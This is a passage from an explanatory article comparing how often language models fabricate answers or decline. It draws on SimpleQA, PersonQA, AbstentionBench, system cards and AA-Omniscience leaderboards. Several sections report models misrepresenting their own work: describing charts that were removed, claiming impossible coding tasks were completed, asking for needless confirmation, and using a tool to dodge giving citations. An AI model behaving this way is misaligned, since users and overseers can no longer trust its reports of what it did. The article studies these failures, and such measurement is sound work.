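| Claude 3 Sonnet (medium) | 25.0% | 5.7% | 19.3% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude 3 Opus (large) | 60.4% | 23.5% | 36.9% | 48% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini (small) | 99.1% | 8.6% | 90.5% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-4o (large) | 99.0% | 38.2% | 60.8% | 98% | 38% |

Opus attempted more than twice as many questions as Haiku. The two fill rates cover different sets of questions, but the totals are enough to compare the models on the questions that neither got right. Haiku's wrong answers on those questions make up at most 19.6% of the test. Opus gave wrong answers to 36.9% of the test, and Haiku answered at most 5.1% correctly, so Opus's wrong answers on those questions make up at least 31.8%. That is at least 1.6 times as many as Haiku's.

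Unless hedged errors explain the difference, the larger model, Opus, clearly fabricated more than Haiku when both lacked a correct answer. Which model is better overall depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Opus's attempt rate was 35.7 points higher, which added 18.4 points of correct answers and 17.3 points of wrong ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Opus had a net score of −13.4, slightly better than Haiku's −14.5. At any penalty much above 1, Haiku scores higher.

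Larger models did not always guess more, even within Claude 3. Sonnet, the middle model, behaved almost exactly like Haiku. Only Opus attempted many more questions, and it also knew much more. Anthropic may have trained all three models to answer above a similar level of confidence, which Opus reached more often because it had at least partial knowledge of many more subjects. Anthropic may also have post-trained Opus differently. The three grades are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

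The two GPT-4o models, which answered almost every question, show no such effect. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a similar test with Chinese questions, also found that both rarely declined, with GPT-4o mini declining 0.9% of questions and GPT-4o 1.4%. Wrong answers fell from 61.5% for GPT-4o mini to 39.3% for GPT-4o, while the fill rate stayed high, at 99% and 97%.

At least one OpenAI model had answered each English SimpleQA question incorrectly, which could inflate the fill rates of OpenAI's models relative to Claude's. But the GPT-4o models also hardly ever declined on the Chinese questions, which were written separately, so the selection of the English questions cannot account for much of the gap.

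That gap is far larger than any effect of size. Haiku and GPT-4o mini both answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, but Haiku's fill rate was 21% and GPT-4o mini's was 99%. Anthropic's large model had a fill rate about 28 points higher than its small one, while OpenAI's large model was less than one point lower than its small one. OpenAI's rate was higher than Anthropic's by 78 points among the small models and by 50 among the large ones. In 2024, the developer's training policy mattered much more than size for whether a model would guess. Size could still affect how a policy worked in practice, as it may have for Opus.

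### Avoidance in newer models

As a group, later models have neither continued the decline in avoidance nor reversed it. In the February 2026 tests on SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.5 had a fill rate of 48%, the same as Claude 3 Opus two years earlier, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 97%.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that five models were near the upper end of that range. When a factual question contained everything needed to answer it, they answered 98.3% of the time. Correct answers made up 59.9% of all replies and wrong ones 38.5%, a fill rate of 96%. Most of the 12 abstentions were on multiple-choice questions that had lost their answer options, so the models almost never declined for lack of knowledge.

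The models hesitated much more often when a question was visibly incomplete than when it was complete but they didn't know the answer. When the researchers removed the person or thing that a question was about, the models asked for clarification 34% of the time, and the rate was similar for all five. They answered the other two thirds of these questions, and 52% of those answers were wrong.

Some newer models have become better at rejecting impossible tasks. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired solvable problems with flawed versions. Across 30 pairs, Claude Opus 5 recognised the flaw in 15 cases where the earlier Opus 4.8 did not, and the reverse never happened. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol differed on only one of the 21 pairs used to compare them. However, a model could notice that a problem was impossible and still report it as solved.

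Sorting replies into correct, avoidant and incorrect also hides some caution. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), models often pointed out the problem with an unanswerable question and then answered it anyway. They did so in 42% of wrong answers from Microsoft's Phi, 60% of those from GPT and 70% of those from Claude. Such a reply still counts as incorrect, but it warns the reader, which the plausible wrong answers in the *Nature* study did not reliably do.

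In *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?*, Moros-Daval (2025), one of that study's researchers, describes replacing any answer below a chosen confidence level, such as 80%, with "I don't know". She aims to judge such thresholds by question difficulty as well as overall accuracy, so that people can expect either a correct answer or "I don't know" on questions they consider easy.

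## Reasoning training in OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-6

Since 2024, OpenAI and other developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These reasoning models are much better at mathematics and programming than earlier models. But o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, fabricated more about people than its predecessor, o1. Four months later, the company released a small reasoning model that fabricated far less than the one it replaced. Both differences came mainly from changes in how often the models declined to answer.

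### o3 knew more than o1 and invented more

OpenAI (2025) reported the o3 result in a system card, a document describing a new model's safety tests. The company compared o3 and the smaller o4-mini with o1 on SimpleQA and PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined (derived) | Fill rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
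| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

The card reports wrong answers as a "hallucination rate" without defining the denominator. OpenAI divides by all questions on SimpleQA, and the derived columns are based on the assumption that it does the same on PersonQA. If OpenAI divided by only the questions each model attempted, the PersonQA fill rates would be 17% for o1, 71% for o3 and 52% for o4-mini, so o3 would still have guessed far more often than o1.

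On PersonQA, o3's share of correct answers was 12 percentage points higher than o1's, and its share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Because o3 knew more, its fill rate could have risen by a factor of 1.3 (the break-even factor) without producing more wrong answers than o1, but it rose by a factor of 2.7. With o1's fill rate, o3 would have answered only about 12% of the questions wrongly, fewer than o1 did. o3 also guessed more on the questions that neither model could answer, unless it failed on more than a third of the questions o1 had answered correctly.

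OpenAI said o4-mini hallucinated more than o1 and o3 because smaller models know less about the world. This fits the comparison with o3, since o4-mini had a slightly lower fill rate and gave more wrong answers only because it knew less. But it does not fit the comparison with o1, because with o1's fill rate o4-mini would have been wrong on about 19% of the questions instead of 48%.

OpenAI observed that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and said that finding the cause would take more research. It described the effect on SimpleQA as minor. But o1 had already given a wrong answer, instead of declining, on 83% of the SimpleQA questions it didn't get right, so o3 had little room to guess more.

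Whether o3 was worse for users depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o1 had a net score of 31 on PersonQA and o3 had 26, but o3 would score higher if the penalty were below about 0.7.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it attracted, and noted that OpenAI appeared not to have shared further details of PersonQA. Outsiders therefore can't check the questions or the grading. The comparison also can't show that reasoning training itself causes fabrication, because o1 is a reasoning model too. On SimpleQA in 2024, the first version of o1 declined 9% of questions, while the non-reasoning GPT-4o declined only 1%. If training caused the change in o3, it must have been because of how OpenAI trained it, or how much.

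### Rewards for correct answers only

One likely cause is the reward in reasoning training, which typically gives a model credit for a correct final answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Benchmarks that score this way influence which models developers prefer, but a training reward changes the model directly. If one guess in twenty is right, training reinforces whatever led to that guess, but it never reinforces saying "I don't know".

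Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained each on about 40,000 competition maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then gave the models three sets of unanswerable questions. Two contained maths problems with missing or contradictory information, and the third contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located.

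All four models declined less often after training. On one of the maths sets, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. In nine of the twelve combinations of model and test, the trained model declined at most 2% of the questions. In one example, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers on a blackboard, which the problem didn't state, and confidently answered 37.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave the models a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to them. The three larger models then declined between 70% and 99% of the unanswerable test questions, and their accuracy on ordinary maths usually fell by 5 points or less. The smallest model still declined almost none of the unanswerable maths problems, and declined most of them only when 30% of its training problems were unanswerable. It was also a specialised maths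 model, so its size may not be the reason.

This remedy teaches a model to recognise a faulty question, which is different from recognising its own ignorance. Declining an answerable question, such as one about Adam Kalai's birthday, still earns no reward, so training still favours a guess. The improvement on unanswerable factual questions is also hard to interpret, because the models may have learned to decline most questions that were not maths. The study did not check for this by testing factual questions that have answers.

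In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in larger models. Their benchmark draws on 20 datasets and contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. For example, a user might ask for a dog's dose of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. DeepSeek's R1 Distill started as Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 started as Qwen 2.5 32B. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average. They did worse even in maths and science, the subjects reasoning training concentrates on. However, both had learned to reason by imitating written examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training with rewards.

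Tülu 3, an open family of models, allows a more direct test because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers, and then on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, mostly improved abstention, though not on questions that lacked necessary context, where abstention got worse. Reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers then reduced abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut answers makes models worse at handling uncertain questions.

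Size, by contrast, had almost no effect on abstention. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters scored about the same on average. The automatic grader agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences on this benchmark mean little.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that such models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but do not abstain on the unsolvable ones. In AbstentionBench, both reasoning and ordinary models abstained more when instructions described when to do so. These results suggest that training reduced the models' tendency to abstain when in doubt more than it reduced the doubt itself.

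### Longer reasoning and questions once declined

Most AbstentionBench questions have no definite answer, whereas a model that fabricates a birthday has been asked for a real fact it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* is closer to the birthday case. It tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions that have answers, including 800 from SimpleQA, and varied how long each model reasoned.

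Beyond a modest amount, more reasoning rarely improved accuracy. For example, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in correct answers. But between the lowest and highest settings, the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model.

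Nearly all of this increase came from questions the models had previously declined. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to such questions. The opposite happened with xAI's Grok-3 mini, which gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned for longer. In 93% of the cases where an error disappeared, the model declined to answer instead of answering correctly.

The written reasoning gives some idea of how this happens. When asked what year an AI association had honoured a researcher, gpt-oss-20b declined to answer after brief reasoning. When it reasoned for longer, it went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong, and invented supporting details along the way.

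The paper calls this confirmation bias, and adds that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort but only 17% of the way through at high effort. However, the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after roughly three times as many words. Its position is therefore weaker evidence of confirmation bias than the repeated answers and invented details.

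There is also a mathematical reason why more reasoning cannot supply a missing fact. Without a search tool, everything the model writes comes from what it has already stored. If the answer is equally likely to be any of *m* possibilities, and the model holds an amount of information *I* about which one is right, then

**chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2)/log *m***

For a birthday the model has never seen, *I* is zero and *m* is 365, so the bound is 88%. The bound is loose, since the true figure is 99.7%, but it holds however long the model reasons. Declining to answer counts as failing to give the right answer, so the bound doesn't limit how far a model can avoid fabrication.

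The limit disappears when the model can look things up. On 200 difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool went from 41% to 53% correct as its reasoning increased, and its wrong answers fell from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, increasing its reasoning nearly 20-fold left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

Turning reasoning on had a different effect from making it longer. The study reports SimpleQA results for six models, both with reasoning off or at its minimum and with a modest amount of reasoning.

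| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Fill rate, off → on (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 31% → 25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 97% → 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 33% → 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 49% → 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 80% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 51% → 34% |

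The fill rate fell in four models and rose in two. Qwen3-8B is the most informative case, because reasoning cut its wrong answers by more than half without helping it recall more facts. Reasoning apparently helped it identify questions it couldn't answer. GPT-5's accuracy doubled, so it must have stored many answers that it couldn't produce immediately.

The rises are less clear. The researchers used different prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 with and without reasoning. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes declined to answer because a tight limit had cut its reasoning short, so some of its later wrong answers came from completing a search that the limit had previously interrupted.

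Reasoning before answering can either reveal a gap in a model's knowledge or lead the model to make something up that hides the gap. This may explain why, in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, more reasoning made s1.1 abstain less on some unanswerable maths problems but had mixed effects on o1.

### GPT-5's small models declined far more often

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced o3 and o4-mini with reasoning versions of GPT-5 in several sizes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the old and new reasoning models on SimpleQA without web search, along with the non-reasoning GPT-4o and its replacement, gpt-5-main.

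| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined (derived) | Fill rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |

OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini was nearly as accurate as o4-mini but had a third of its fill rate. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train both models to reason, so that method does not necessarily produce a model that guesses at everything. The company says it focused on reducing hallucinations when its models rely on their own knowledge, but the card's section on hallucinations does not explain how the training changed.

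The large model, gpt-5-thinking, improved much less, and OpenAI calls its gain over o3 slight. As a result, the most capable of the three GPT-5 reasoning models gave the most wrong answers. From gpt-5-thinking-mini to gpt-5-thinking, the fill rate rose by a factor of 2.7, which exceeded the break-even factor of 1.7 that the larger model's extra knowledge allowed. Unless gpt-5-thinking lacked many facts that gpt-5-thinking-mini knew, it also fabricated more on the questions that neither could answer.

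This is the opposite of what OpenAI had said about small models four months earlier. The difference resembles the one between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus in 2024, and as in that case, the cause could be partial knowledge of more answers or less cautious training. Many users would still prefer gpt-5-thinking, because it has the higher net score at any penalty below about 2.4 per wrong answer.

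Instructions can make a model decline much more often than it does by default. In the study of reasoning length, GPT-5 was told to answer only when it was sure. It made up answers to about 25% of the questions it lacked the knowledge to answer when it reasoned briefly, and roughly 40% when it reasoned at length, compared with 89% for gpt-5-thinking in OpenAI's test. This matches the gains that Kalai and colleagues saw when they stated a scoring rule. The same instruction made GPT-5 mini decline more than 80% of all questions, so the researchers left it out for that model.

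Differences of a few points between system cards mean little. OpenAI reported o3's SimpleQA accuracy as 49% in April and 54% in August, and warns that results for earlier models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly from launch figures. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card later compared the model's August and October versions. Correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and wrong answers rose from 49% to 52%, so the update did not improve recall and may have slightly reduced it.

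The GPT-5 card's section on hallucinations also omits PersonQA. SimpleQA is a poor substitute for judging whether OpenAI reversed the change from o1 to o3, because o1's fill rate on it was already high, at 83%. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was 89%, so it was still somewhat more likely than o1 to guess when it did not know.

### Questions about images that were not there

The largest improvement in the GPT-5 card was on a test in which OpenAI asked models questions about charts from CharXiv with the images removed. The grader classed o3's replies as deceptive in 87% of cases, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

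OpenAI uses "deception" for any reply that misrepresents a model's reasoning or actions, regardless of intent. Describing a chart that isn't there fits that definition. It also resembles fabrication, because the model presents specific details it cannot know.

OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking for situations much like this one. It removed important content from users' requests, disabled tools or made them return errors, and set coding tasks that the model could not complete. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The card's results suggest the benefit was largest on tests that resembled this training.

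| Test | Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts with the images removed | Deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench | Abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |
| SimpleQA | Fill rate (derived) | 100% | 89% |

These measures use different scales, but the contrast is large. The model that nearly stopped describing missing charts still failed to abstain on almost half of the AbstentionBench questions where it should have, and it guessed on most questions about facts it did not know.

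A missing image is also easier to detect than a missing fact, because the prompt either contains an image or does not, whereas a model has to judge from uncertain memory whether it ever learned a birthday. The test is good evidence that rewarding honest admissions works, but weak evidence that GPT-5 had become much better at recognising gaps in its knowledge.

### OpenAI's own tests up to GPT-6 Astra

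With GPT-5, OpenAI also began to report factual errors in replies to prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access picked out the factual claims in each reply and checked them. Gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower share of claims with an error than o3, and 78% fewer of its replies contained a major error. Humans and the grader agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was correct, and OpenAI says the grader was usually right when they disagreed.

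These figures matter more to most ChatGPT users than SimpleQA does, but the models could browse the web during the test. They could look up facts they didn't know, so the improvement may reflect better searching as well as less guessing.

OpenAI also tested longer answers with browsing switched off, using public sets of prompts for biographies or detailed explanations. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, but on SimpleQA its share of wrong answers was 40%, only slightly below o3's 46%. The type of question probably explains part of this difference. In a biography, a model can leave out a date it is unsure of without mentioning the omission. The error rate counts only the claims it makes, so the missing date doesn't count as an error, whereas a SimpleQA question can be about the date itself.

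On the conversation test, error rates rose after GPT-5 and then fell below their GPT-5 level. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's figures for incorrect claims were 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The shares of replies with at least one major error were 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8%, respectively. These percentages aren't comparable with a fill rate, because most claims in ordinary conversations concern things the model knows or can look up.

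OpenAI also changed its deception tests. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it measured the behaviours from the GPT-5 card again, using prompts representative of ordinary use. It added two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmation, and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Rates on representative prompts should be much lower than rates on tests designed to provoke a failure, so a low figure for GPT-5.4 would not mean it had improved on GPT-5's 9% for missing images.

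OpenAI had meanwhile set up a web page, the safety evaluations hub, to publish its models' hallucination rates and other safety results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the company should update it regularly. Updates would help only if the tests stayed the same, since changing the prompt or giving the model a search tool can alter a score more than a new model does.

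One of the gains reported for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, concerns claims about its own work rather than about facts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to claim it had completed work it had not done. The finding comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks.

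This continues the testing that began with GPT-5's impossible coding tasks. A model that reports its own work honestly could still invent a birthday, because it can check its record of what it did but may have no record of the date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions, in a clarification added six days after publication, that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Independent scores on AA-Omniscience are more direct evidence of how well GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 recall facts without web search than any test of completed work.

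## AA-Omniscience: knowledge and fabrication compared across current models

AA-Omniscience asks models from all the main developers the same questions and reports each model's accuracy separately from how often it guesses. On the leaderboard Artificial Analysis showed at the start of November 2026, the most accurate model was far from the least likely to invent an answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, more than any other model, but gave a wrong answer to about 69% of the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the rest.

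### How the test works

The original version, from November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. One question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court. The correct answer is Faulkner County, and the grading instructions give "Polk County" as an example of a wrong one. "Polk County" is a typical fabrication because it is plausible.

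A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then discarded or revised the ambiguous ones. One question asked which case "addressed remoteness of damage in contract law", and the program revised it to ask for the Privy Council case of 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many developers to check that they were hard enough. Generating questions automatically makes the test easy to extend, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may favor GPT-5 models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

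The models work without tools or documents. They are told in the prompt to give just the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong one. The fill rates therefore show how often models guess when discouraged from doing so, and models may guess more in ordinary use.

A grading model sorts the replies into four groups, adding partial answers to SimpleQA's three. If the correct heating value for a type of coal is 24.8, "25" is a partial answer and "28.0" is incorrect. Partial answers count as failures but not as fabrications. The grader also treats some hedged replies more leniently than SimpleQA's does. In one of its examples, a model says it does not know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but that it could have been either of two people, and the grader should mark this as not attempted. The incorrect group should therefore contain fewer openly uncertain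 guesses, which brings it closer to fabrication as defined here.

### Two sets of questions and three graders

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the first results because its grades matched human grades more closely than those of the other models the team tried. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Gemini 3 Flash Preview replaced it in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced that model in August.

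Artificial Analysis (2026) described the August change as having a small effect because most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests of general capability, moved by less than a point. But the fill rate then made up only 4% of the index, so a 25-point change in a model's fill rate would move its index score by one point.

The questions also changed. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. It warns against comparing scores between versions. In September, Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the old questions, which implies a fill rate of about 73%. On version 1.1, it had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, which implies a fill rate of about 69%. Because the questions differ, the lower fill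 rate is not evidence that Anthropic changed the model.

### Launch results: similar knowledge, different habits

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch. Four of them show how loosely knowledge and guessing were connected.

| Model (version 1, November 2025) | Correct | Wrong (derived) | Fill rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 (derived) |
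| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 (derived) |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered the same share of questions correctly, but the share GPT-5 answered incorrectly was 10 percentage points higher. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer questions correctly than either but had the best net score of all 36 models. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more correct answers than incorrect ones.

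Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude 4.1 Opus repeat a pattern from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus knew more than Claude 3 Haiku but also fabricated more. The fill rate was 1.8 times as high for 4.1 Opus as for 4.5 Haiku, while the larger model's extra knowledge could have offset a rise of only 1.3 times. Unless Opus failed on more than half of the questions Haiku got right, it also fabricated more on the questions that neither could answer. However, the two models come from different generations, so they differ in more than size.

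An overall score also hides differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The smaller Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

### Size and general capability in open models

Developers usually publish parameter counts for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among these models, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rose with size, but larger models did not consistently have lower fill rates. The largest open models they tested had the highest accuracy, but Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, beat models of similar size and some larger ones on net score. In their launch announcement, they note that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 because of its 51%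 fill rate.

Part of the reason lies in how the net score works. Writing *a* for accuracy and *f* for the fill rate, both as fractions,

**net score = 100 × [*a* − *f*(1 − *a*)]**

For a model with 20% accuracy and an 80% fill rate, lowering the fill rate by 10 points adds 8 points to the net score. With the fill rate unchanged, accuracy would have to rise by about 4.4 points to produce the same gain. At 68% accuracy, the same cut in the fill rate adds only 3.2 points. A small model's net score therefore depends heavily on whether its developer taught it to decline to answer, while knowledge matters more for models at the top of the leaderboard.

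General capability was also a poor guide to performance on AA-Omniscience. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but badly on AA-Omniscience because they guessed so often, and Llama 3.1 405B did the reverse. The mismatch was milder among the top models in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first on the Intelligence Index but Claude Fable 5 led AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score.

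These comparisons show that size does not predict the fill rate across models from many developers, but they do not show what happens when a developer changes only the size. One pair of models comes closer to testing that. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed fill rates of 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B. If the models have 3 billion and 39 billion parameters, as their names suggest, a 13-fold difference in size within one family made almost no difference to how often they guessed. However, the leaderboard named these models because their fill rates were among the lowest, so they may not be typical.

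### The current leaders

The next table covers version 1.1. Artificial Analysis names the top three models on each measure, and the other figures follow from those scores. For example, a model outside the top three for net score cannot have scored more than 46, so if we know its fill rate, we can calculate the highest accuracy it could have.

| Model (version 1.1) | Correct | Wrong | Fill rate | Net score |
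|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most about 53% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% | at most 46 |
| Command A+ | at most 53% | 7% to 14% | 14% | at most 46 |

Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Fable probably also fabricated more on the questions that neither model answered correctly. This would be false only if Carbon correctly answered more than half of the questions Fable got wrong or declined, which is unlikely because Carbon knew less, or at least answered fewer questions.

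Argon, the other Gemini 4 model in the table, had the lowest fill rate of any model, but per 100 questions it gave at least 10 fewer correct answers than Carbon and at most two or three fewer wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least about four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Command A+, from the Canadian company Cohere, had the third-lowest fill rate, at 14%. This rate is very little evidence of what the model knows, because the leaderboard only puts an upper limit of 53% on its accuracy, and its true accuracy could be far lower.

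### From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro

Google's models used to guess more often. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. That works out to about 53% correct and 40% wrong, a fill rate of around 85%. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported fill rates of 88% and 85% for Google's models, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1.

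Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly halved the wrong answers given by Gemini 3 Pro, with almost the same accuracy. In April 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and gave 3.1 Pro the highest net score, 33. They had put 3.1 Pro's accuracy at 55% in March, which implies that it answered 22% of questions wrongly and had a fill rate of about 49%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to decline questions it would have answered incorrectly. Withholding Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random to match 3.1 Pro's attempt rate would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points instead of one. But the figures don't show whether Google improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones or taught it to use an ability it already had, because 3.1 Pro's accuracy when forced to answer every question is unknown. If that accuracy was 56%, the model separated right answers from wrong ones very well. If it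 was 60%, the calculation applied earlier to gpt-5-thinking-mini gives an AUROC of about 0.81, which is ordinary.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's fill rate fell, rose and fell again. All the figures below are for the original questions, though the grader changed along the way.

| Model | Tested by | Correct | Wrong (derived) | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
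| GPT-5.1 (high) | January 2026 | 34% to 37% (derived) | 32% to 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | about 86% (derived) |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | September 2026 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most about 60% (derived) |

GPT-5.1 knew slightly less than GPT-5 but gave far fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5, released later, had the highest accuracy of any model, at least 20 points above GPT-5.1's, but gave more wrong answers than GPT-5.1. Its extra knowledge could have offset a fill rate about 1.5 times as high as GPT-5.1's, but the rate was 1.7 times as high. This is a recent case of a much more knowledgeable model fabricating more than its more cautious predecessor from the same developer.

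GPT-5.6 was not among the August leaders, where third place required a net score of 35 and an accuracy of 60%. In September, Jackson and colleagues gave Astra the top net score, 44. Its accuracy was no higher than 65%, the third-best figure on the list. Even at 65% accuracy, a model that guessed as often as GPT-5.5 would have answered 30% of the questions incorrectly, while Astra answered at most 21% incorrectly. More knowledge can therefore explain less than half of Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5, and possibly none of it. The August change of grader might explain some of the improvement, but it could explain most of it only if it affected OpenAI's models unusually strongly.

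### Claude by tier and generation

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic's most knowledgeable model no longer guessed more often than its second most knowledgeable. Jackson and colleagues published these results in August and September, using the original questions and the same grader throughout.

| Model | Correct | Wrong (derived) | Fill rate (derived) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 60% | 25% | 63% | 35 |
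| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 62% | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 63% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

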